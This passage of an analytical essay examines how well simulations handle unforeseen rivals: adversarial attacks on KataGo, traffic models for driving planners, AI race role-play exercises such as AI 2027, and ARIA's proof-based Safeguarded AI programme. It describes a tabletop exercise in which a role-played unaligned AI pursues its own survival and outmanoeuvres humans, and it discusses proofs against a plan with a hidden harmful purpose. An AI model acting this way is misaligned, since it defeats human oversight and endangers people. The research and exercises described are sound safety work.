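| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

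The defences made attacks take more computing power, and the program trained against adversaries for nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to them. But it coped poorly with variants of these attacks that human players find no harder to handle. The separately trained attack needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target, although it rarely won once KataGo searched more deeply. In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from recapturing.

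In the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defences withstands an attacker who adapts to it. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well a current network would resist these attacks.

### Driving: three kinds of simulated traffic

Go opponents try to win, but most drivers only want to get past. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents nuPlan, a driving simulator that can therefore show what happens when the missing agents aren't hostile. Each 15-second run starts from a moment in about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and the planner under test controls one car. The planner scores up to 100 for making progress, driving comfortably and staying a safe time away from collisions, but it scores zero if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

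*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three kinds of surrounding traffic that testers can choose from. In recorded traffic, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, even if the planner's car is now in their way. In rule-based traffic, each car follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that works much like adaptive cruise control. Each car responds to the car ahead but ignores cars in neighbouring lanes, including one about to merge. In learned reactive traffic, a neural network trained on human driving controls the other cars and responds to everything nearby.

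In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic with a learned model called SMART. Every half second, SMART uses the current scene to choose each car's most likely next movement from a fixed set of 1,024. Hagedorn and colleagues compared 13 planners and a replay of the human driver's recorded path, which they count as a 14th planner.

On the standard test of 1,090 scenarios, 12 of the 13 planners scored lower in SMART traffic and one was unchanged. The average loss was about four points and the largest was eight. Rule-based cars leave large gaps and give way early, which had made the planners look better than they were. In lane changes and some turns, however, several planners did better with SMART, because its cars reacted to them and made room.

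### Errors in the score and errors in the ranking

A simulator that overstates scores can still be used to choose the best planner if the errors don't change the planners' order. If planner A is truly better than planner B, the simulator still ranks A first as long as it overstates B's score by less than A's true lead plus the amount it overstates A's score.

Rule-based traffic distorted the rankings very little in Hagedorn and colleagues' standard test, although they conclude that it does distort them. Among the 13 planners' rounded scores, only one of the 78 pairs changes order, and it is near the bottom of the table. On a harder test of 280 scenarios, two pairs change order, and CaRL, which learned by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, stays first. If SMART is taken as the standard, the rule-based simulator was good enough for choosing a planner for ordinary traffic but less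 suitable for certifying one. A tester who required 85 points would have passed the planner PLUTO, which scored 87 in rule-based traffic but 84 with SMART.

The planners ranked differently under the two traffic models in crowded lane-change scenarios, which include extra cars that were not in the original recordings. At the highest density, a planner called PlanTF came first in rule-based traffic with 74 points, ahead of a simple planner that itself uses the IDM formula and scored 63. With SMART, PlanTF fell to 42 and the simple planner came first with 53. If the SMART scores are taken as true, rule-based traffic overstated PlanTF's score by 32 points and the simple planner's by only 10, which reversed their order. Two other planners fell from 61 to zero. Each density had only ten scenarios, so a single scenario could move an average by up to ten points, but one or two unlucky runs can't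 explain falls of 61 points.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a different learned traffic model and got a different pattern. On a random selection of scenarios, their eight planners kept the same order as in rule-based traffic. On the hard ones, the planner that had been third came first. Most of the learned planners gained points, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues had found that most lost them. The two studies have several planners in common, and their rounded scores on the hard scenarios make the disagreement clear:

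| What drives the test car | Hagedorn and colleagues: rule-based → learned | Peng and colleagues: rule-based → learned |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based planner) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Replay of the human's path | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |

The studies' scores differ by no more than a point in rule-based traffic, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the learned traffic. PDM-Closed scores higher than the Diffusion Planner in one version of that traffic and lower in the other. Peng and colleagues believe their traffic shows how well learned planners interact with other cars. Another possible reason is that only the cars interacting most with the test car react in their simulation, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. This keeps the traffic close to the recording, which may favour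 planners that imitate human drivers. Replaying the human's path also scores high, which fits this explanation.

### How closely simulated drivers match real ones

Both learned models resemble real traffic more closely than the rule-based cars do. Hagedorn and colleagues report that over eight seconds, the paths of SMART's cars differ from the recorded ones by 0.75 metres on average, against 9.6 metres for rule-based cars. On a combined measure of realism with a maximum of 1, SMART scores 0.76 and the rule-based cars 0.62. Peng and colleagues measured how varied the cars' paths were, and the real recordings scored 0.988, their learned traffic 0.987 and rule-based traffic 0.841. The learned cars left the road slightly more often than the recorded ones, 4.8% against 4.4%, while the rule-based cars never did, which made them less realistic on this measure.

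These comparisons cover how people drove around other people. A planner may do things that no human in the recordings did, and the recordings can't show how drivers would respond. This may be why two traffic models that both match the recordings well can still rank planners differently. Tests on real roads could show which ranking is right, but neither study includes any.

### Does a wider population of opponents close the gap?

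If self-play fails because it offers only one kind of opponent, one remedy is to train against many. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that self-play tends to overfit to a single opponent and to forget how to beat earlier ones. A common fix is to keep a pool of past versions of the agent and choose opponents from it, favouring the hardest to beat. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) goes further and trains a poker program against a league of strong players, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players written by hand.

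Some evidence suggests that opponents don't need to be so varied. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested a program that had learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play, training exploiters against frozen versions of it much as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The exploiters won about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones, so self-play made this program harder, though not impossible, to exploit.

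*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-rated agent from each of several two-player training methods, including population-based ones, and trained an exploiter against it. Nearly all the agents were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but each one's exploiter eventually beat it more than half the time. Even an agent that withstood this kind of search could still have weaknesses, because the search can miss them.

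Widening the population also takes a lot of computing power. *DiffFP* (2025) reports diminishing returns as populations grow, and notes that limited computing power fills them with undertrained opponents. In the nine-round defence of KataGo, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and every attack found was a variation on the ring. Rewarding opponents for being different can also backfire. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that in a cooperative cooking game, agents trained this way may sabotage the game when paired with an unfamiliar partner, so they look varied without representing different sensible ways to play. The paper's proposed method prevents this by requiring each agent's behaviour to remain rational.

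In driving, the wider population is more likely to work, because other drivers aren't searching for the planner's weaknesses. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Planner, which learned from recorded traffic, scored 90 in recorded traffic but 83 when the other cars reacted. CaRL, which practised inside the simulator, scored about 91 in both. But CaRL had trained with rule-based cars, and its score in the most crowded lane changes fell from 66 to 29 when Hagedorn and colleagues switched the traffic to SMART. They suggest training CaRL with SMART traffic but had not yet tried it.

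An attacker has the advantage of moving last, because it can study the finished planner and look for weaknesses that training missed. Training can cover only the opponents that somebody has thought of or a search has found. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while the attacker is still learning. Losing games while it adapts does KataGo little harm, but a laboratory that relied on such a defence may not survive its first loss to a rival.

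## AI race scenarios and role-play exercises as forecasts

Nobody can rehearse a race to build advanced AI thousands of times, as researchers can with a game of Go. People who want to know how such a race might unfold instead write scenarios, which are detailed stories of a possible future, or hold tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the leaders of governments and companies and choose what those actors do, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result. Human judgement replaces most of the computation that a simulation of these actors would need, but somebody still has to decide which actors to include.

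### Three ways to choose the cast

In an exercise with a closed cast, the organisers fix all the roles at the start. For example, participants in the "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, form a single committee of the US government and respond to a crisis that the organisers have already written. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) A closed cast makes sessions easier to prepare and compare. The organisers can still introduce an unlisted rival by announcing, say, that a start-up has released a model as good as anyone's. But nobody plays the start-up, so it will not hide its progress, look for allies or find a way around sanctions.

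If the facilitator of a role-play exercise is allowed to add actors, a new rival can arise from what the participants do. For example, if they close a laboratory, the facilitator might decide that its researchers start a company abroad, and ask someone to play that company. But the facilitator also decides how often this happens, and may add a newcomer because the session has gone quiet. If newcomers appear in half the sessions, that may reflect the facilitator's habits more than how often new rivals would arise in reality.

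Organisers could also let newcomers arrive at a set rate. In a game of ten one-year turns, they might roll a die each turn and add a company whenever it shows a six. This would add 1.7 companies per game on average, and about 16% of games would have no newcomers. Because chance decides which games get a newcomer, organisers could compare games with and without one, much as in a randomised trial. But a fixed rate ignores the participants' choices. If they publish their research, entry should become easier, so organisers might add a company on a five as well. The organisers would also have to justify the odds, and decide what each newcomer wants and how capable it is.

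### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI, intended to explore possible futures and teach people about the risks. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

In the version designed in 2019, participants form four teams, which represent two states and two multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe freely, and divides its AI research among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on which. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber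 power, though some results also depend on dice.

Teams very often stole one another's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) or secret methods, and the victims frequently found out only near the end of the game. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for AI safety. Games tended to end better when states cooperated, and when teams paused development to check that their systems were safe before reaching AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution is "perhaps less realistic".

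The thefts are relevant to new agents because stolen weights could give a group outside the race a powerful AI without the cost of training one. But the game has only four teams, so the thief is nearly always an actor already in it. A laboratory can therefore learn from the game that theft is a danger, but it learns little about what a criminal group or a small state would do with the weights.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game's fixed set of actors is a limitation. The game focuses on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but they observe that small start-ups have led the development of the most innovative AI. Start-ups outside the set can appear as shock events but have no role in the larger story. The game represents OpenAI only through Microsoft, which the designers included mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

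The designers held their second major workshop in February 2020. At least three companies founded since then have become important AI developers: Anthropic (2021), DeepSeek (2023) and xAI (2023). That is about one every two years, and at that rate four or five would appear during a game that covers ten years. Three arrivals are too few to estimate the rate reliably. If newcomers arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every eleven years to more than one a year. The rate has probably also changed, since investors became much more willing to fund AI companies after 2022.

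Participants also had trouble playing their roles. Players from the United States and Europe were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and even US citizens struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. They would presumably find it even harder to play a company that doesn't exist yet.

The game did better on the pace of AI progress, but partly by accident. Its designers set a faster pace than they expected so that participants would consider that possibility, and through 2024 it was surprisingly close to reality. This supports the game's use as a teaching tool, but the designers had not meant the pace as a forecast.

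All these observations come from three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. Most participants were young, well educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America. The 43 games therefore share many assumptions, which may explain patterns that recur in nearly all of them.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by a team including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. In the story, AI becomes better than people at AI research and builds still better AI, reaching superhuman ability by the end of 2027. Its two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one not, depend on decisions by governments and other powerful groups. When announcing it, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

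In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A specific story gives readers something definite to examine, but it is less likely to be true than a vague one. For example, a story with twenty independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of getting them all right. The details in a well-made scenario support each other, so the real chance may be higher, but the whole story is still unlikely to come true.

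The scenario represents the leading US developer as a fictional company, OpenBrain, with the other developers three to nine months behind. Another fictional company, DeepCent, represents China's leading developer. The writers therefore don't have to guess which real companies will lead. If an unknown start-up overtakes everyone in 2026, a reader can treat it as OpenBrain.

But using one company to represent several hides how many rivals there are. If OpenBrain proposes a pause and each rival has an independent 10% chance of secretly breaking it, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one rival and 47% with six. A newcomer can therefore affect the outcome even if it never takes the lead and behaves exactly like the companies already in the story.

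The AI 2027 team also runs tabletop exercises that start from the scenario but can end differently. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one with about a dozen participants, playing roles such as the US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the scenario's pace whatever the participants did.

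Steven Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The results made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The exercise could therefore include an unaligned AI that planned for its own goals, which the four teams of Intelligence Rising don't provide for in the same way. However, the organisers had to include the AI as a role from the start. Adler also notes that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's. The exercise can show that an unaligned AI would win, because a real one should do at least as well as Adler with the same opportunities, but a loss for the AI is much weaker evidence that a plan is safe.

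Two later exercises show how strongly the result can depend on one role. In one, the US president's team was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily. This may be because China has less leverage than the United States. But each exercise was a single game with the AI's goals drawn at random, so the difference may be partly luck.

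### How AI 2027 compared with events

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, or about eight months of the scenario's progress per year. Most qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
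|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US developers | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

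The graders used the result to adjust the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, the step from AI that can do all coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the calendar changes the pace but keeps the same story and actors, so it can't represent a new company that joins the race and changes the order of events. It also can't correct the error in the predicted lead, which matters a great deal to the plot. With a lead of one month instead of six, a company can't spend three months checking its AI and still be ahead.

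A reader of the grading objected that no company could be called the leader any more, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The Epoch Capabilities Index does have a leader, but the number of lead changes is a poor measure of how fast new rivals appear. It includes cases where a company overtakes its own earlier model or a few established companies repeatedly overtake each other, and it leaves out a newcomer that reaches second place.

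In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate, with some exceptions. The post's writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on AI 2027. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but the restrictions came in late 2022 and the Diplomacy result came the same year. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialise. Many people write scenarios and readers remember the ones that came true, so one good scenario can't show how accurate they usually are.

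### Language models in the players' seats

Language models can play thousands of games, far more than people can. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a platform that uses language models to play open-ended war games. It comes from IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. IQT's games let intelligence officers try out AI assistants in imagined future jobs, so they are mainly used for training and testing.

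In a simulation built in 2026, language models play AI companies. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek-Chat plays DeepSeek. Each turn is a year in which the computing power available in the United States and China grows and a scheduled event may occur, such as new tariffs on AI hardware. Each model then reasons in writing and chooses up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. The models can also exchange short messages. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini checks that the actions are allowed, and panels of the same three models score the results.

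The builders ran dozens of three-year simulations. Claude's company consistently improved the most relative to its starting point, but no company finished with twice the runner-up's score, the threshold for a dominant win. Runs in which the companies exchanged messages scored higher on general prosperity. DeepSeek's company kept becoming more transparent and democratic, contrary to its assigned values, and the builders don't know why. They regard these results as preliminary and make no claims about longer periods.

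The scoring may explain some of the results. Claude, GPT and Gemini are judges as well as players, while DeepSeek is only a player. Claude may have succeeded because its strategy was better or because the judges favour its writing style. Changing the weights in the score also changed the results heavily. The companies bought more computing power when resources counted for more, and showed more restraint when the judges' view of their behaviour counted for more. A forecaster would need to know which weights, if any, match the incentives of real companies.

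No new actors can enter during a run. None of the seven actions creates a company, and none of the four sample scenarios introduces one. The companies' AI systems never act separately from the companies, so an unaligned AI can't break away. The builders designed the program so that they could add more actors, but a newcomer played by one of the same models might reason much like the existing companies. KataGo's self-play had a similar weakness, because its simulated opponents shared its blind spots.

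### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Social scientists have long built agent-based models, in which many simulated people follow rules and interact, to see what patterns emerge. Some now use language models to simulate the people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such studies. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour looked believable. Most drew their conclusions from a single run, even though the same model can behave differently each time.

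Comparing a simulation with human data is a better check, but only if the comparison covers the behaviour that matters. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to see how a new ranking algorithm would affect arguments. They would learn little by checking that the simulated posts read like real ones, because the result depends on when users react to each other. Larooij and Törnberg call for operational validity, meaning that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. An AI race simulation would need to predict when companies break agreements, steal secrets or enter the race, and checking that its press releases are realistic would not test this.

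In one of the reviewed studies, simulated users had a stronger tendency than people to follow others in liking or disliking a comment. If language models playing AI companies also follow each other too readily, a simulation will exaggerate how fast cooperation spreads and how fast it collapses.

A language model's training data may also include accounts of the events it is meant to simulate. A model playing a European government in 1914 may start a world war because its training data describes World War I. One study of simulated wars tried to test for this by hiding or revealing the countries' names and by changing the facts. Training data can't include the outcome of a future AI race, but a recent model may well have been trained on AI 2027, and its moves might follow that story instead of the simulated situation.

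Running the four-company simulation dozens of times gives a better estimate of what it tends to produce than a single run would, but adds no evidence about whether real companies would do the same.

### Finding possibilities and estimating probabilities

People who run these exercises can reply that they are exploring possibilities, not estimating probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenario planning as preparation for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. They cite Shell, which used scenario planning to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

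This is a good defence of much of the work. A laboratory that has never considered the theft of its model weights can learn from one game in which a rival steals them, and it can improve its security without knowing how likely the theft is. A forecaster who had given an event a probability of zero can also benefit, since later evidence can't raise it.

The same defence makes it harder to justify fixing the list of actors in advance. An exercise meant to reveal neglected possibilities should leave room for new rivals, and the organisers can add one without estimating how likely it is. They could hold one participant in reserve and let someone outside the session decide who that person will play.

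The defence also doesn't cover every conclusion people draw from exercises. "A pause can prevent a disaster" describes a possibility, but "pauses usually lead to better outcomes" is a claim about frequency. The second claim is true of the games in Intelligence Rising, but the same few people produced the rules and results of those games. A government deciding whether the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks needs to know how often real pauses would work, which it can't learn by counting good endings in those games.

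Recording predictions could show whether exercises also help with forecasting. Before a session, the organisers would write questions that can be settled by a set date, such as "By the end of 2028, will a company not on our list release a model within six months of the leader?" Participants would give probabilities before and after playing, and a similar group would give theirs after spending the same time reading about AI. Once the answers were known, the organisers would use a proper scoring rule to check whether playing had improved the forecasts more than reading. When language models play the exercise, the share of runs in which an event occurs could serve as the forecast.

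The record would need many questions, because the organisers can't learn how often their 90% forecasts come true by running another hundred games. Forecasts that all depend on how fast AI improves would also tend to be right or wrong together, so some questions should concern other matters, such as thefts, agreements and new companies.

Forecasts made without role-play already provide a baseline for judging these exercises. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that predicting benchmark scores that were too high shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much. It also cautions that people who think benchmarks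 are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Predicting benchmark scores well would therefore not establish that an exercise can predict which rivals will arise or what they will do.

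## World models built to verify an AI's plan

Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI's plan keeps a danger below a stated limit. Role-play exercises can reveal a danger and forecasters can estimate how likely it is, but neither can provide that guarantee. The researchers would write a formal model of the world, train an AI inside it, and let the AI act only after proving that it rarely causes harm in the model. In the most ambitious version, the AI would carry out a plan to end the period in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI. Other groups would be developing AI throughout, so the proof would have to account for rivals, including some that don't exist when the plan begins.

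### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, the software engineer David Dalrymple described such a plan under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained it at greater length in a post that Dalrymple proofread.

To build the world model, AI systems close to human ability would first translate existing scientific knowledge into a formal language in which every state, action and rule has an exact mathematical meaning. Human experts would review each change, much as programmers review each other's code. The level of detail would vary, so the model would simulate the chemistry in a room only if somebody there was running a chemistry experiment. Some AI systems would also search for futures that the model allows but experts would find very surprising, because these may expose mistakes.

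People affected by the plan would then state their requirements, with AI systems helping to express them in the model's language. Most requirements would rule out harms, because the plan has to avoid a catastrophe but doesn't have to satisfy every human value. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping sound below 80 decibels but doesn't require understanding music.

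Developers would train a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. During training, a simulator would search for the worst outcomes the model allows and expose the policy to those it finds.

A program called a model checker would then try to prove that the trained policy meets the requirements with high probability. One method, branch and bound, divides the possible situations into groups and calculates an upper limit on the risk in each. If a group's limit is too high, the checker divides that group further. An AI could suggest which groups to divide. Bad suggestions would waste time but could not make the checker accept a false proof. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, although model checking of agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

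Representatives of the people affected would review any policy that passed and decide whether to deploy it for a limited time. The top-level policy would set tasks for narrower agents, and each agent's reward would turn negative if it hadn't stopped by its deadline. Kolly and Segerie give a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the top-level policy as examples. After that week, people could start again if they disliked the results. The davidad post also considers a limit of several decades for the top-level policy. The length of the limit matters greatly if rivals may appear, because a small weekly risk accumulates over decades.

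### From the proposal to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, which backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, uses the word "gatekeeper" for a system that checks an AI before deployment. Ordinary safety tests put a finite list of questions to an AI and give little assurance about other questions. A gatekeeper would instead require a proof that covers every starting condition C in a set I:

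for every C in I, P(the AI's behaviour leads to an unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p.

An AI could do the hard work of finding the proof, because a much simpler program would check the proof, and people could verify that program by hand.

Dalrymple also gives a sample safety requirement:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

To test this, the checker compares two versions of each simulated future, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing, with the same chance events in both. Harm done by a rival counts against the plan if the plan provoked the rival, but not if the rival would have harmed the same people anyway. An AI that does nothing meets this requirement, so a plan to end the danger from AI would need a separate requirement that it succeed. The plan could fail that second requirement because of a rival it did nothing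 to provoke.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a wider family of approaches with the same three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof, which people can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

### How the programme changed course

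The programme began in mid-2024. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine UK teams were working on the applications strand in April 2025. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he probably would not have chosen any of the applicants. AI was improving so fast that he expected general-purpose systems to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

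ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* (version 2, May 2026) that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, for example by securing critical software.

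People who had thought carefully about other developers made an assumption about them that failed within about two years. This failure did not refute a proof about the whole world, but a world model for ending the danger from AI would need many assumptions of the same kind.

The eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million, include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. In its call for further projects, ARIA asks teams to state the threats they assume, prove that their software resists them, and work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its page lists no completed demonstration of a gatekeeper.

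The clearest evidence that AI can help with such proofs comes from ordinary software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written from within ARIA, describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. The proof needed no model of rivals or governments because it concerns only what the program does with a file.

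### When a proof in the model holds in the world

A proof in a model holds in the world if the model allows everything that could happen in the world. The model may also allow things that could never happen, which makes the proof harder to find but no less valid. ARIA's theory teams call such a model a sound over-approximation. For example, a model in which a rival may launch in any week covers a launch in week 30, but it does not cover a start-up if it allows only established companies to launch.

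Dalrymple's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build a model that is accurate enough to support a plan for ending the danger from AI and that human experts can fully understand. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected building the model to be one of humanity's most significant science projects but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on their post found the cost estimate very implausible and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe.

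In the davidad post, Dalrymple argues that if one of the plan's hypotheses were false, developers would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is persuasive for the hypothesis that model checking is feasible, because developers who can't find a proof won't deploy the policy. It is much less persuasive for a model that omits a kind of rival, because the omission makes the proof easier to find. The AI systems that search for surprising futures may also miss the omission, because they examine futures that the model allows, and a single run in which no start-up appears looks ordinary. The Go program KataGo had an exact model of the rules and still lost to opponents of a kind missing from its simulations.

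### Modelling the rival explicitly

The most direct remedy is to include the rival in the model, with its resources, goals and responses to the plan. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis does this on a very small scale, with a game between two AI developers. Each chooses either "safe" development, which uses powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees, or "mainstream" development. He assumes that the chance of an accident is 0.6% under safe development and 50% under mainstream. He chose the 50% to represent a lack of confidence either way, not as an estimate from data. He also assumes that safe development would take ten years to end the danger and earn about 17% of normal profits in the meantime, and that a safe developer has only a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream one.

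| A developer's payoff | Other developer is safe | Other developer is mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so the game has two stable outcomes: both choose safe development, or both choose mainstream development. Safe development has the higher expected payoff only if the other developer is more than about 57% likely to choose it too.

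Dalrymple's game has no newcomers, but a small extension shows how they could matter. In this extension, one mainstream developer is enough to reduce everyone else's payoffs to those in the right-hand column, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of choosing safe development. With five rivals, the chance that all of them choose it is 59%, so safe development is still the better choice. A sixth rival reduces the chance to 53% and makes mainstream development better. A newcomer could therefore end the cooperation even if it was as cautious as everyone else. Kolly and Segerie raise the related difficulty that the major laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year while they carried out the plan.

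A model that includes a rival's reasons for acting can show how the plan would change the rival's behaviour. But its accuracy depends on predicting the rival, who may be as capable as the modeller. Predicting such an agent is sometimes impossible and often takes too much computation.

### Planning for the worst rival within limits

The verifier can avoid this prediction by stating limits on the rival and assuming the worst behaviour within them. For example, the limits might be that a rival has at most a set amount of computing power, cannot break standard encryption, and has at most a 1% chance of appearing in a given week.

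Dalrymple wanted the world model to handle such limits through infra-Bayesianism, a theory that extends Bayesian reasoning to Knightian uncertainty. In the part he relies on, the planner keeps a set of probability models instead of one. It calculates each plan's expected value under every model and chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest.

The earlier example compared an open plan, worth 100 without a rival and 20 with one, to a guarded plan, worth 80 without a rival and 60 with one. The open plan was better if the chance of a rival was below one third. If the planner can only narrow that chance to between 10% and 50%, the worst case for both plans is 50%. The open plan is then worth 60 and the guarded plan 70, so the planner chooses the guarded plan.

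The set also has to be convex, meaning that if it contains two models, it contains every mixture of them. This doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the expected value of a fixed plan under a mixture lies between its values under the two models. So in the example, the planner only has to check 10% and 50%.

In a comment on the davidad post, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote that if an unaligned AI proposes a plan with a hidden harmful purpose, at least one model in the set needs to be accurate enough to show the harm, so that the plan fails the proof. He added that the set can't be so broad that sensible plans fail too. Soares thought a small example should be possible if the idea works, and reported that Dalrymple agreed. Kolly and Segerie, who in 2023 knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation, suggested starting with a toy version of the video game Super Mario.

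The main advantage is that the proof holds however a rival responds to the plan, as long as the response stays within the limits. But real rivals are usually less hostile than the worst case, so some good plans will fail the proof.

### Proving safety for a short time and renewing the proof

The verifier could also prove a claim about only the next week, and repeat the proof every week with new information. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis mentions a similar engineering method, the black-box simplex architecture. Before the AI takes an action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller would still be very likely to bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Because every permitted action leaves a route to safety, the engineer can prove by induction that the system stays safe, apart from the small chance of failure at each step.

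The method works well if a safe state exists. A backup controller might stabilise a power grid by disconnecting part of it, but switching off the laboratory's AI would not stop a rival. Weekly proofs can therefore miss a slow threat. If a rival needs 26 weeks to build a data centre and can do no damage until it finishes, a proof that no damage will occur in the coming week would succeed in each of the first 25 weeks. By the 26th week, it may be too late to respond. To prevent this, each weekly proof would also have to show that the laboratory will still have an effective response at the end of the week, which means modelling what the rival might do later.

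### How a weekly limit adds up

The last two approaches work together, since a verifier can assume the worst within limits for one week and then renew the proof. Say that a rival appears in a given week with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and that its appearance makes the plan fail with a probability of at most 0.5. The worst case for one week is then

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

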